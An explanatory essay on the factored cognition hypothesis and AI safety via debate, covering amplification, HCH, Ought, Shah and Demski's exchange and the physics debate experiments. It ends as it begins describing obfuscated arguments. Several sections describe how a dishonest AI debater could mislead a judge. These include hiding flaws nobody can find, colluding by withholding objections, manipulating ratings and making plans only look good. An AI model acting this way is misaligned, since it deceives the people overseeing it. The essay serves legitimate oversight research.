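# The factored cognition hypothesis as a premise of AI safety via debate

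## Debate, amplification and the idea of breaking questions down

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model, with limited time and knowledge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They hoped it would get honest answers from AI systems even on questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

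The usual argument for that hope depends on the claim that hard questions can be split into easier ones, and those into easier ones again, until what remains is simple enough for the judge to check directly. This claim is called the factored cognition hypothesis. A related method called amplification relies on it even more heavily than debate does.

### Work that people can neither do nor check

Developers train an AI system by scoring what it does. In the board game Go, the rules determine the score. For labelling photographs, people can show the system the right labels. Few people could work out the motor commands for a robot's backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot did one. Irving and colleagues wanted to address the harder case, in which a person can neither produce the answer nor tell a good answer from a bad one. The flaw may be too subtle to spot. A second AI system could point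 it out, but the person would then have to judge whether the alleged flaw is real, which may be just as hard.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the paper that set out amplification, uses the design of a city's transit system as an example. A developer could train an AI system to imitate human planners, but their judgement may be far from the best possible. Waiting to see how well each network serves the city would give better evidence, but each data point would take ten years. Developers often fall back on something they can measure quickly, and Christiano et al. think the danger lies there. A system that maximises users' reported satisfaction may learn to make the network only look good, or to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

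*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the same difficulty with a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct or how to improve it, and so needs help from AI to give useful feedback. Debate and amplification are two ways to organise that help.

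### One round of debate

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can. The same model can play both sides. After training, the system can answer without a debate, and the reason to trust its answer is that it learned to give answers that survive an opponent's challenges.

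Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, propose Alaska and Bali respectively. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't see anything else to say that could change the judge's mind, and gives up.

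A complete case for one destination would be an enormous tree of considerations, objections and replies. A debate follows a single branch of that tree from top to bottom, so the judge in this example never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The debaters choose the branch, and a debater who abandons it loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

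A judge can check one branch instead of the whole tree because an opponent chooses the branch. Counting primes is a clear example. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^100, a range too large for the judge to search. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until, after a hundred halvings, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test whether that number is prime. If Alice's original total was true, she can answer truthfully at every step and pass the final test whichever halves Bob picks.

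Few questions that people care about can be broken down as neatly as that. For the others, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the honest debater, meaning the one that argues for the correct answer and says nothing it believes is false, should tend to win. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that could hold in one setting and fail in another.

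Later researchers still described debate as shrinking a disagreement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the goal as setting AI models against each other until the problem comes down to "a manageable subtask". The paper introduced a set of rules under which the honest debater needs far less computation. A more recent paper, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

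### One cycle of amplification

In amplification, a person and an AI assistant work together, without a contest, on a question that is too hard for the person to answer directly. The person asks a helpful subquestion, and a copy of the assistant answers it. After seeing the answer, the person asks another, and after a set number of subquestions writes an answer to the original question. The original question and final answer become training data. The assistant learns to produce in one step what the person and several copies of the assistant produced together, and the next cycle starts with this better assistant.

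At first the assistant's answers are useless, and the person works without them. The assistant learns to answer simple questions first. The person can then use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and the assistant learns from those answers too. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person asks subquestions and combines the answers.

For the transit system, the person might ask which of two designs is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Construction costs split into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. A decomposition tree is a question laid out like this, with levels of subquestions that end in things someone can check directly. Putting the answers back together requires value judgements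 as well as facts, such as how much risk is acceptable, and the authors hope that the assistant will absorb those judgements along the way.

Christiano and colleagues' approach requires that a person can coordinate several copies of the assistant to do better than one copy alone. The collaboration can be very inefficient. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, the assistant can still learn from them.

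Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification, and they regard the two as roughly equivalent in theory. In practice, the person's task differs a good deal. In amplification, the person has to come up with the subquestions, whereas in debate the debaters do that and the judge only has to assess what they present. There might be a good way to split a question that no human is clever enough to find, and *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, an online introduction to both methods, gives this possibility as one motivation for debate.

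### Fifteen minutes and a hundred copies

If every cycle of amplification worked perfectly, the assistant would end up behaving like an imagined tree of people known as HCH. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that contains itself, as the tree does. The easiest introduction is a thought experiment on Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*.

A person with 15 minutes and a computer can answer many questions by looking up facts, doing some calculations and weighing a few considerations. But someone new to the relevant physics could not learn enough in that time to give a good answer to "What does a field theory look like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken?" Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry between two basic classes of particle.

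Now suppose you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as you are and also has just 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that you see their answers at once. Each copy can also delegate to 100 copies of its own. With three layers of helpers, the tree contains about a million people, who together work roughly 250,000 hours. That is more than a century of full-time work, though nobody works for longer than 15 minutes. HCH extends this tree to infinitely many layers.

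A person could learn about supersymmetry in a century, with plenty of time to spare, but nobody in the tree gets that long. A physicist who has worked through a textbook starts the next problem with experience from the earlier exercises and a sense of which approaches tend to work. A copy in the tree has only what you knew at the start, the subquestion it received and any answers that come back from below. At the top, you have to write the first subquestions without understanding the words in the question. One copy might explain "field theory" and another "spontaneously broken", and both could pass the unfamiliar terms in their explanations further down. Perhaps enough layers of written explanations can replace the learning one person would normally do. Ought posed this as an open question, asking which tasks would stay out of reach, "if any".

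Real amplification would fall short of HCH. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of chess, which the unlimited tree could play perfectly by exploring every possible game, but a trained assistant could not explore them all. HCH is therefore a generous test. If the unlimited tree cannot answer a question, an assistant that learns by imitating the tree is unlikely to answer it.

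### What Ought meant by factored cognition

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded the non-profit Ought to find ways for machine learning to help people think. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* records a $525,000 grant to the new organisation in May 2018. Paul Christiano, a co-author of both the debate paper and the amplification paper, also gave money and sat on Ought's board. Stuhlmüller presented the research under the name "factored cognition" in a series of talks in April and May of that year. Ought ran experiments on the idea with human participants and later turned to language models. Ought (2023) announced in September that it had spun off Elicit, its AI research assistant, as a separate company. Most of the staff moved to Elicit, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

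Ought used "factoring" to mean splitting a task into many small, mostly independent pieces. A small piece took one person about 15 minutes. Independence was the more demanding condition. In Ought's design, each question had its own workspace, where a person could take notes, ask subquestions or reply, and a different person worked on each subquestion in a fresh workspace. If the question concerned a whole book, people passed along a pointer that the next person could open. Workspaces shared only what came in with the question and what came back as answers, and the contributors were people "who don't know the big picture".

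Ought accepted such a harsh restriction because it wanted training data. When someone thinks about a problem for a month, most of the thinking leaves no record that a machine could learn from. If the same work is split into short, self-contained steps, everything each step depends on is written down, and a model can learn to imitate the step. Ought's 2022 tutorial, also called *Factored Cognition*, adds that explicit steps make a language model's reasoning easier for people to supervise.

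People can divide up the work of producing an answer in this way (factored generation) or the work of checking one (factored evaluation). Ought (2020) tried factored evaluation on arguments about film reviews, showing each participant only one step of an argument. This was stricter than debate requires, since the judge usually reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

Ordinary division of labour is much looser. An engineer who designs one pier of a bridge has seen the drawings for the whole bridge, and can tell a colleague that the soil survey casts doubt on the entire plan. Someone who receives only the question "what load will this pier carry?" may answer it correctly and never notice that it was the wrong question. Christiano and colleagues point out that organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of one assistant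 would not have. This is reasonable support for their modest assumption that several coordinated copies can beat one, but weaker support for factored cognition as Ought meant it, because the members of an organisation share a goal they can all see and often years of common background.

### If some questions do not break down

Some hard questions may have answers that rest on many weak clues that are informative only in combination, or on concepts that an expert uses well but cannot explain to an outsider. Irving and colleagues raised both worries in 2018. Amplification would probably stall on such a question, because the person has to work out how to break it down. It is less clear whether debate would stall too, because the debaters do the searching. Debate may need only a weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis, in which a checkable breakdown exists, whereas amplification needs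 a strong version, in which the person can find it. If even the weak version fails for some question, the honest debater might still win in some other way, or might persuade the judge that the matter cannot be settled. Irving and colleagues would accept that second outcome, but they warn that it could be disastrous if the dishonest debater wins with an argument the judge cannot see through. Debate's reliance on the hypothesis therefore depends on which of these outcomes to expect for the questions where people would most want an AI system's help.

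## What debate assumes about how questions break down

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, set out the strong and weak versions of the factored cognition hypothesis in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The strong version is that, for any question, a person can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer.

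The weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis holds that every question with a correct answer has a decomposition tree that argues for that answer, and that a person can verify the tree piece by piece, no matter who finds it. At each leaf, the person can tell directly that the answer is correct. Higher up, the person can tell that an answer is correct if the answers beneath it are. The person must also never approve a wrong answer when the answers beneath it are right.

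Shah argues that amplification needs the strong version, as does HCH if researchers want to treat it as the standard for a very good answer. He thinks the weak version is enough for debate, provided that the AI debaters are capable enough to find the tree so that people don't have to.

The gap between the weak and strong versions depends on how much computing power one allows. If a good tree exists, someone with unlimited computing power could find it by trying one tree after another, and the weak version would then imply the strong one, but no real person or assistant could search that way.

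### Why an honest debater wins

Shah's proof concerns a debate in which the players take turns and can go on for as long as they like. He claims that an honest debater who goes first will always win.

1. The honest debater takes a finite decomposition tree for the correct answer. The weak version guarantees that a tree exists (Shah notes that it should also say "finite"). The assumption about the debaters' abilities guarantees that she can find it.
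2. She states the subanswers and says that her answer follows from them. By the weak version, the judge can verify that it does.
3. Her opponent must dispute one of the subanswers or concede. This is a rule of the game, and some versions of debate lack it.
4. If the opponent disputes a subanswer, she defends it in the same way, using the part of the tree below it. Each dispute brings the debate one level closer to the leaves. The tree is finite and the debate has no time limit, so they reach a leaf unless the opponent concedes first.
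5. The judge verifies the leaf, and the honest debater wins.

A debater who always wins by being honest has no reason to switch strategies, so honesty is an equilibrium strategy for her. If both debaters speak at the same time, then by a similar argument, an honest debater has at least an even chance of winning, which is the most anyone can guarantee in a symmetrical game where one side's win is the other's loss.

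### The total of 1,024 invoices

Suppose the judge can add two numbers at a time but has time to look up only one invoice. Alice says that 1,024 invoices come to £614,400. She splits this into £300,150 for the first 512 and £314,250 for the rest, and the judge confirms that the two figures add up to her total. Bob must dispute one of them, and he picks the second. They keep halving the disputed set, as in the debate about primes, and after ten halvings they are arguing about one invoice, which the judge looks up. If Alice told the truth throughout, the invoice matches her figure whichever halves Bob chose. The judge has done ten additions and read one invoice.

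Now suppose the true total is £614,300, and Alice has overstated one invoice by £100. Two half-sums that add up to a false total can't both be true. Bob works out which one is false, disputes it, and does the same at every level. He ends at the invoice that Alice overstated, and the judge sees that it is £100 less than she said.

Shah's five steps cover only the case in which Alice is honest. To catch her when she is lying, the judge must never accept a wrong answer when the subanswers are correct. Here the judge can avoid that mistake by adding the subanswers. Bob must also know which half is false. If he picked halves at random, he would have one chance in 1,024 of reaching the altered invoice.

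The judge also accepts much of the argument without anyone checking it. After Bob disputes the second half, the judge accepts Alice's figure for the first because Bob would have objected if it were wrong. Demski is uneasy about this. An unchallenged claim is probably true once both debaters play well, but early in training many false claims may go unchallenged, and the judge would still have to treat them as true.

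Demski also doubts that an opponent will always either dispute a subanswer or concede. In his example, one debater says that 2 + 2 = 4 and breaks the sum down into 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The other says that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less than that. When asked which of the first debater's subanswers is wrong, the second debater says that he doesn't know, but that a long argument could easily contain a hidden mistake. If the debate turns to his argument, he can defend 2 + 3 = 6 by claiming that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on without reaching a leaf. Shah prefers rules that make each debater challenge the other's argument, and adds that the debate could explore both arguments in parallel with twice the work. The invoice debate is safe under such rules, but it may not be if the debaters argue freely and the judge just picks a winner at the end.

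### When there is no way to split the question

Suppose the question is whether the supplier made up some of the same 1,024 invoices. An experienced auditor reads the whole pile and is convinced that it did, because the amounts are a little too regular, the descriptions all sound alike, and the busy months fall at odd times of year. Part of the question breaks down well. Alice could say how many invoices fall just below the limit for a manager's approval, and she and Bob could settle that number by repeatedly halving the pile. But suppose no count settles whether invoices were made up, and every sign has an innocent explanation. The auditor's confidence then comes from how the signs fit together, compared with the hundreds of other sets of books the auditor has read.

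The proof fails at its first line because Alice has no tree of subquestions to start from. Even if she truthfully lists every sign of cheating and Bob admits them all, the judge still won't know whether the supplier cheated. Splitting the pile of invoices in half doesn't help, since each half may look normal on its own. The rest of the proof is sound, but it doesn't apply here because there is no false subanswer to dispute and no single invoice that would settle the question.

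Irving and colleagues discuss this kind of difficulty. One debater could summarize all the evidence, and the other could challenge any part of it. They write that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are not sure it gives the right result in general. For arguments that rest on many weak signs, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each one, so that an opponent can attack a weak sign only if the other side has overstated it. That would keep Alice honest about each sign, but the judge would still need to know how strong the evidence is when the signs are combined, which is most of what the auditor knows and the judge doesn't.

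### Harth's model of an ideal debate

Harth (2020), in the series of posts that begins with *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, reached much the same condition as Shah in a different way. In Harth's model, every statement has a difficulty for a given judge, and 1 is the hardest that the judge can handle. The first debater answers the question and then explains the answer with a list of statements, the last of which is always that the others imply the answer. The second debater points to any statement on the list, including the last, and the first debater explains it in turn. When the first debater decides to stop, the judge tries to verify the statement they have reached. If the judge isn't confident that it is true, the second debater wins.

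Suppose the first debater plans an explanation for everything the opponent might point to. The plan is a tree, and the opponent will steer towards the hardest statement in it. The first debater therefore wants the tree whose hardest endpoint is as easy as possible, and wins with a true answer if

min over trees T ( max over paths p in T ( d(p) ) ) ≤ 1,

where d(p) is the difficulty of the statement at the end of path p.

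Harth then proves that this condition is equivalent to a simpler one that leaves out the debaters. Consider a collection that starts with every statement the judge can verify directly and grows by repeatedly adding every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements already in it. An honest debater can win exactly when the correct answer eventually enters the collection. The proof works up one level at a time, because a tree with k + 1 levels is an explanation whose parts each have a tree with k levels or fewer. The simpler condition is very close to the weak version, and Shah read it that way.

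The result assumes that both debaters are as capable as possible and that the first one tells the truth. It leaves open whether a liar could also win. Harth found no matching theorem for HCH, because in HCH a person has to come up with the subquestions, and some people do this better than others. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows the difference between the two. The key step is to ask whether any finite set of primes can be used to construct a new one. Many people could follow the proof once they had seen that question, but would never have thought to ask it.

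### The analogy with complexity theory

The best-known theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the problems grow. A computer can solve problems in the class P in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, a solution may be hard to find, but a computer can check one in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

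Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, and give the debaters unlimited computing power. With no debaters, H can answer a question q only if it is in P. If one debater may offer a statement x for H to check, the answer is yes when

∃x H(q, x),

which means that some x exists that H accepts. This covers NP. If Bob may then reply with a statement y, the answer is yes when

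∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

In words, Alice has a statement to which Bob has no successful reply. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. The proof is short because, by a standard textbook result, every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula. The debaters play the formula out one symbol at a time.

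One example is a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Finding who wins with perfect play means considering an enormous tree of possible games, but two perfect debaters could settle it by playing one game. The judge would only need to know the rules and count the score.

We can learn little from the theorem about whether messy questions have trees. A PSPACE problem has one by definition, and H can evaluate the end of every branch without error. Nobody has a formula with these properties for whether a supplier is honest. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only". In the exchange with Demski, Shah said he used the theorem to gauge how much debate could extend a person's abilities, and asked whether anyone thought it proved anything about safety in messy situations.

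Demski thinks it gives the wrong picture of the judge. He imagines a person using an AI system to plan a salesman's route between cities. A computer can easily add up the distances on any proposed route, but this person approves any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distances. With such a judge, a single statement isn't even enough for debate to solve the problems in NP, because the most persuasive statement may have nothing to do with the length of the route. The later rounds would mostly correct the judge's mistakes, and might add no power to solve harder problems.

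Randomness can make the answer misleading even when the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a computer simulation, such as a model of a physical system, in which the debaters repeatedly halve the simulation to narrow their disagreement to one step. If every step includes some random noise, one debater can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible and passes the judge's check, but the final result is extremely unlikely. In theory, including the random numbers in the question solves the problem. Irving and colleagues doubt that real AI systems could learn to play that version of the game, and they leave open how to design a better one.

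### Existence, search and context

Debate makes three assumptions about decomposition that are easy to confuse: a decomposition tree exists, the debaters can find it, and the judge can check each step with limited context. The auditor's question may have no such tree. An unproved mathematical theorem could have one, in the form of a proof that a patient judge could follow line by line, but debaters who don't know the proof could still fail to find it.

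Bob has to search too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the PSPACE result relies on him to work out which of Alice's subanswers is false, and that this may take far more computing power than writing them did. To check invoices, he only has to add. For harder questions, both debaters may be unable to find the flaw, in which case the argument is called obfuscated.

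Their own rules for debate avoid this by letting Bob choose at random, but only when the tree has a suitable shape. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of published papers support it, and Alice says two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. That is a quarter of the papers she says support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of those at random. If she says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, Alice automatically loses if her argument is this sensitive to error.

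Li and colleagues express the sensitivity as a number ρ, which is 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers. In a tree with d levels, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate often enough makes it very likely that he will. The number of human judgements needed grows in proportion to ρ^d, and they prove that no other rules can do substantially better if the judge's mind is treated as a black box. For the invoices, a false figure for either half makes the total false, so ρ is 2. Over ten levels, the minimum probability is 1/1,024. Choosing at random would therefore take about as much work as reading every invoice, and the debate is quick only because Bob knows where the error is.

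A debate judge can use more context than the participants in Ought's single-step experiments could. In a full transcript, a statement can refer to something a debater said five turns earlier, and the judge may notice that the debater has since changed their story. An argument that fails when strangers judge one step each might therefore still work in a debate.

The problem returns in long debates. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can keep only three in mind at a time. The theory still holds, since an amateur can check that a game of Go follows the rules one move at a time. But people may judge less well when they can consider only a few statements at once.

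Irving and colleagues give another example, in which the debaters disagree about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. The dispute narrows to whether "the free functor from sets to groups is unique". The debaters agree that this functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they wonder whether a debater could get the judge to accept a flawed step. A proof is also an unusually favourable case for debate, because its terms keep the same meaning from one line to the next.

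More recent theory suggests that the judge might need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how many bits of a debate a judge must read. In their scheme, Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, then looks up that step and its two inputs. For any problem that debate can solve efficiently, the amount of reading grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The paper's figure is around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. This assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each step is a simple logical operation that makes sense on its own. The result therefore applies only once a question has been broken into steps like these. It doesn't help with the auditor's question, where the difficulty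 is finding any such steps.

### Fixed lengths and Plato's lunch

Shah's proof assumes the debate can run for any number of rounds, but a real debate has to end. In a debate of N rounds, the honest debater needs a tree with no more than N levels. The weak version of the hypothesis would then have to be that every question has such a tree, which Shah thinks is "presumably not true".

Ten rounds of halving are enough to narrow 1,024 invoices to one, and twenty are enough for about a million. Irving and colleagues suggest treating long chains of reasoning the same way, with one debater stating what the first half establishes and the opponent choosing which half to examine. For this to work, a debater must be able to describe the halfway point briefly, in terms the judge can understand. That is possible for a subtotal, but it may not be for someone's state of mind halfway through writing a novel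 or designing an engine.

If the tree is too deep, Irving and colleagues want the honest debater to say so and prove it. They imagine a debate of 100 moves about who would win a board game. Alice says the game will last too long for the debate to find out. She and Bob then play the game, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that Alice was wrong. Otherwise the judge should accept that the debate can't settle the question.

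Some true answers have no argument tree of any depth. Demski asks what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose it was fish and no evidence has survived. No argument could lead a judge to that answer, so if "correct" means "true", the weak version is false. Shah agrees that debate wouldn't answer "fish". He says an AI system should answer that nobody can know, or perhaps guess based on what people in ancient Greece usually ate. If the opponent disagrees, the honest debater can challenge them to give a better answer, which they will fail to do.

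This reply depends on what "correct" means. Shah suggested that it could mean the answer people would want from an AI system if they knew everything it knew, or the answer they would be justified in believing after much reflection. He later admitted that for much of the discussion he had used a narrower meaning, in which a correct answer is one with arguments that eventually leave the other side without a reply. Demski objected that if "correct" means little more than that a convincing argument exists, the weak version is close to true by definition and therefore uninteresting.

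The cases that matter for safety lie in between, where an AI system has good grounds for its answer but no argument that a person could check. Shah noticed that his two broader definitions classify such cases differently, but he set them aside, giving the example of asking a system how it experiences the colour red. The auditor's question is more practical. Someone could know the answer, unlike the fact about Plato's lunch, so "nobody can know" would be wrong.

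### What the 2018 paper states openly

Irving and colleagues never list factored cognition among the assumptions of debate. Their central claim is about how easily an opponent can refute a lie. They do state the premise when they discuss amplification, where they say that a person who can't answer a question can still split it into subquestions whose answers would let them work it out. They count it as an advantage of debate that no human has to think up the subquestions, but they don't mention that good subquestions must still exist.

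Readers of "AI safety via debate" have to piece together the factored cognition premise themselves. The paper discusses evidence that is hard to combine and concepts that nobody can formalise. It also warns that the PSPACE result may not carry over when AI systems have to reason informally, or when people can't formalise how they judge. But it presents these problems as doubts about whether honesty is the best policy, not as a condition that a question must meet before debate can work. Li and colleagues build the premise into their definitions. They limit their results to problems that have a decomposition tree, in which a simple rule agreed before the debate combines the subanswers at every level, and one human judgement settles each leaf.

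## Whether the assumption is necessary and whether it is enough

Li and colleagues could assume a decomposition tree because they were proving theorems about debate. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski tried to find out how much of the case for debate holds without one.

### Every bad argument has a defeater

Demski started from Armstrong's (2019) question, in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, of whether a world could be terrible by our standards in a way that nobody could ever explain to us. A hellworld, Armstrong's term for a terrible world, might look irresistibly good on the surface, and a powerful AI system could hide the bad parts in details too complex to describe. But Armstrong thought that an honest AI system could at least summarise the problem. Human values come from humans, so it is hard to see how something could violate them if nobody could say, even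 roughly, which value it violated.

Armstrong's honest AI system was a thought experiment, and he was very sceptical that anyone could build one. Demski hoped that debate could do the same job. If an AI system searches a huge number of plans for the one a person will rate highest, it may find one that the person likes only because they have missed something. Demski assumed that for any sufficiently bad plan there is an explanation, which he called a defeater, that would show the person why it is bad.

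Developers can't get reliable defeaters just by training a second AI system to object to plans, since it would learn to argue persuasively against good plans too. Demski therefore also assumed that bad objections have defeaters too, as do bad replies to objections, and so on. This premise is about flaws in arguments rather than subquestions. The judge only has to recognise a good objection when someone makes it, and never has to build up an answer from smaller ones.

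In Demski's version of debate, the judge scores every turn. If a debater makes an objection that seems to defeat the other side's last statement, that debater gets one point and the other side loses two. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets nothing. After each turn, the debate has some chance of ending.

In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work every day instead. The judge agrees, so the second system gets +1 and the first gets −2. The first system replies that a friend could take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge sides with the first system, which gets +1 while the second gets −2. The second system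 then concedes, and both finish on −1. The second system would have done better to concede at the start and finish on 0.

The larger penalty is meant to stop debaters from continuing when they have nothing honest left to say. Suppose a debater can make a false objection that convinces the judge for one turn, until the opponent refutes it. If the penalty for a refuted objection were only one point, the debater would gain a point and then lose it, unless the debate ended first. If the chance of the debate ending before the refutation is p, the lie would gain the debater p points on average. With a two-point penalty, the average gain is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half.

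Demski saw another advantage in this game, which is that both debaters can be honest throughout. In ordinary debate, when one debater gives the best answer, the other has to defend a worse one. If developers had a tool that could detect lying inside a neural network, they couldn't use it to punish lies without also punishing a debater for doing what the game requires.

### How the exchange with Shah ended

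Vojtech Kovarik had made a similar case for debate but concluded that one side's gain must always equal the other's loss. Otherwise, he warned, the debaters might do better by not pointing out each other's flaws. Demski accepted that this could happen in his game. If a convincing false objection is always available, each debater can gain one point by making the other lose two, so both do better if neither objects.

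In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah pointed out that the penalty can also protect a liar. Suppose the first debater proposes something bad and the second knows an honest objection. The objection earns one point, but if the first debater finds a convincing false reply, the second loses two. If the chance of such a reply is q, the objection is worth 1 − 2q on average. The second debater should say nothing whenever q is more than one half, and the person then gets a bad answer unchallenged. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

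Shah also argued that no other scoring rule could fix the worst case, in which every argument, honest or not, has a convincing defeater. The debaters can tell honesty from dishonesty only by how the judge reacts, and in this case the judge can be persuaded to reject any argument. For any honest strategy, there would be a partly dishonest one that scored just as well.

If some honest arguments have no convincing reply, the ordinary scoring rule already works, because in a long enough debate the honest debater eventually makes an argument the opponent can't answer, and wins. Demski's rule is therefore unnecessary in this case, and it doesn't help in the worst case. He added a note to the essay conceding that he had given little reason to prefer it.

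Demski then fell back on an argument about training. He suspected that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to anything, because he had no strong reason to think that people are immune to manipulation. But misleading replies might be harder to find. An AI system that was already mostly honest might stay that way because its first clumsy attempts at lying would lose. Shah agreed that someone could make such an argument. Demski had no training method that would produce honesty in the first place, and he said that spelling out the argument had made him somewhat less confident in debate.

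Shah also conceded that Demski's assumptions imply little about the factored cognition hypothesis. He had first claimed that they imply its weak version, because one could build a tree by asking for the best objection to an answer, then whether that objection succeeds, then for the best objection to the objection. But the judge can't check that an objection is the best one available, and has to trust that the debaters looked hard enough. There may also be no good argument for a correct answer, such as what Plato had for lunch. Even if every bad argument has a defeater, it doesn't follow that every correct answer has a good argument.

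### What the weaker premise buys

The question about the supplier's invoices shows what Demski's premise could make possible when there is no decomposition tree. Suppose Bob finds an innocent explanation for each of 40 suspicious invoices and concludes that the supplier is honest. Alice replies that each explanation is a little unlikely, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if all 40 were true. The judge can understand this without an auditor's experience, so Bob's argument fails. But the judge still doesn't know whether the supplier cheated, because Alice has only shown that Bob's argument is bad, which is easier than showing that her own answer is right.

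This kind of protection could still be valuable. If an AI system proposes a dangerous plan, it may be enough for another system to explain the danger, even if nobody can show the judge what the best plan would be. But the protection depends on what people ask. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a policy might improve the measure someone asks about while doing great harm elsewhere. A debater would have no reason to mention that harm unless the rules rewarded debaters for challenging the question.

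The weak version is therefore not necessary if the aim is only to stop a judge from accepting bad arguments. Demski's premise might be enough for that, if it is true and good arguments at least sometimes survive. To reach a positive answer, the judge also needs an argument to accept. The judge can assess a short argument, such as a proposed route with its distances, as a whole. For longer arguments, Demski suggested that the judge could start smaller debates on points they couldn't settle and use the results to decide the main debate, which would reintroduce decomposition.

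### The physics debates

Even if a tree does exist, the dishonest debater may still win, and researchers learned how easily this can happen by running debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers wanted careful judges who would still find the physics hard, so they began to accept only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

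At first, dishonest debaters used many simpler tricks, such as avoiding precise answers and steering the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers responded with a stricter format. Each debater states a set of claims and objects to the other's, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

This format left a problem with ambiguous language. A debater might say early on that a force is "small" and decide only later whether that means small compared with gravity or with friction. The researchers addressed this with cross-examination. With AI debaters, the developer saves a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which branch the debate has since followed. A dishonest debater must then either settle the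 details in advance, in which case the opponent can attack the flaw, or give inconsistent answers that the opponent can show to the judge. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so in the human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer instead.

In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful by extending it from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a form of cross-examination in their 2026 result on how little a judge needs to read. But these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can find any flaw. In the physics debates, the dishonest debater could often make an argument with a flaw that nobody could find.

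### Flaws that neither debater can find

To construct an obfuscated argument, a debater needs claims whose truth is uncertain even to an expert. Barnes and Christiano describe the method in terms of formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks some statement A that has about an even chance of being true, and claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

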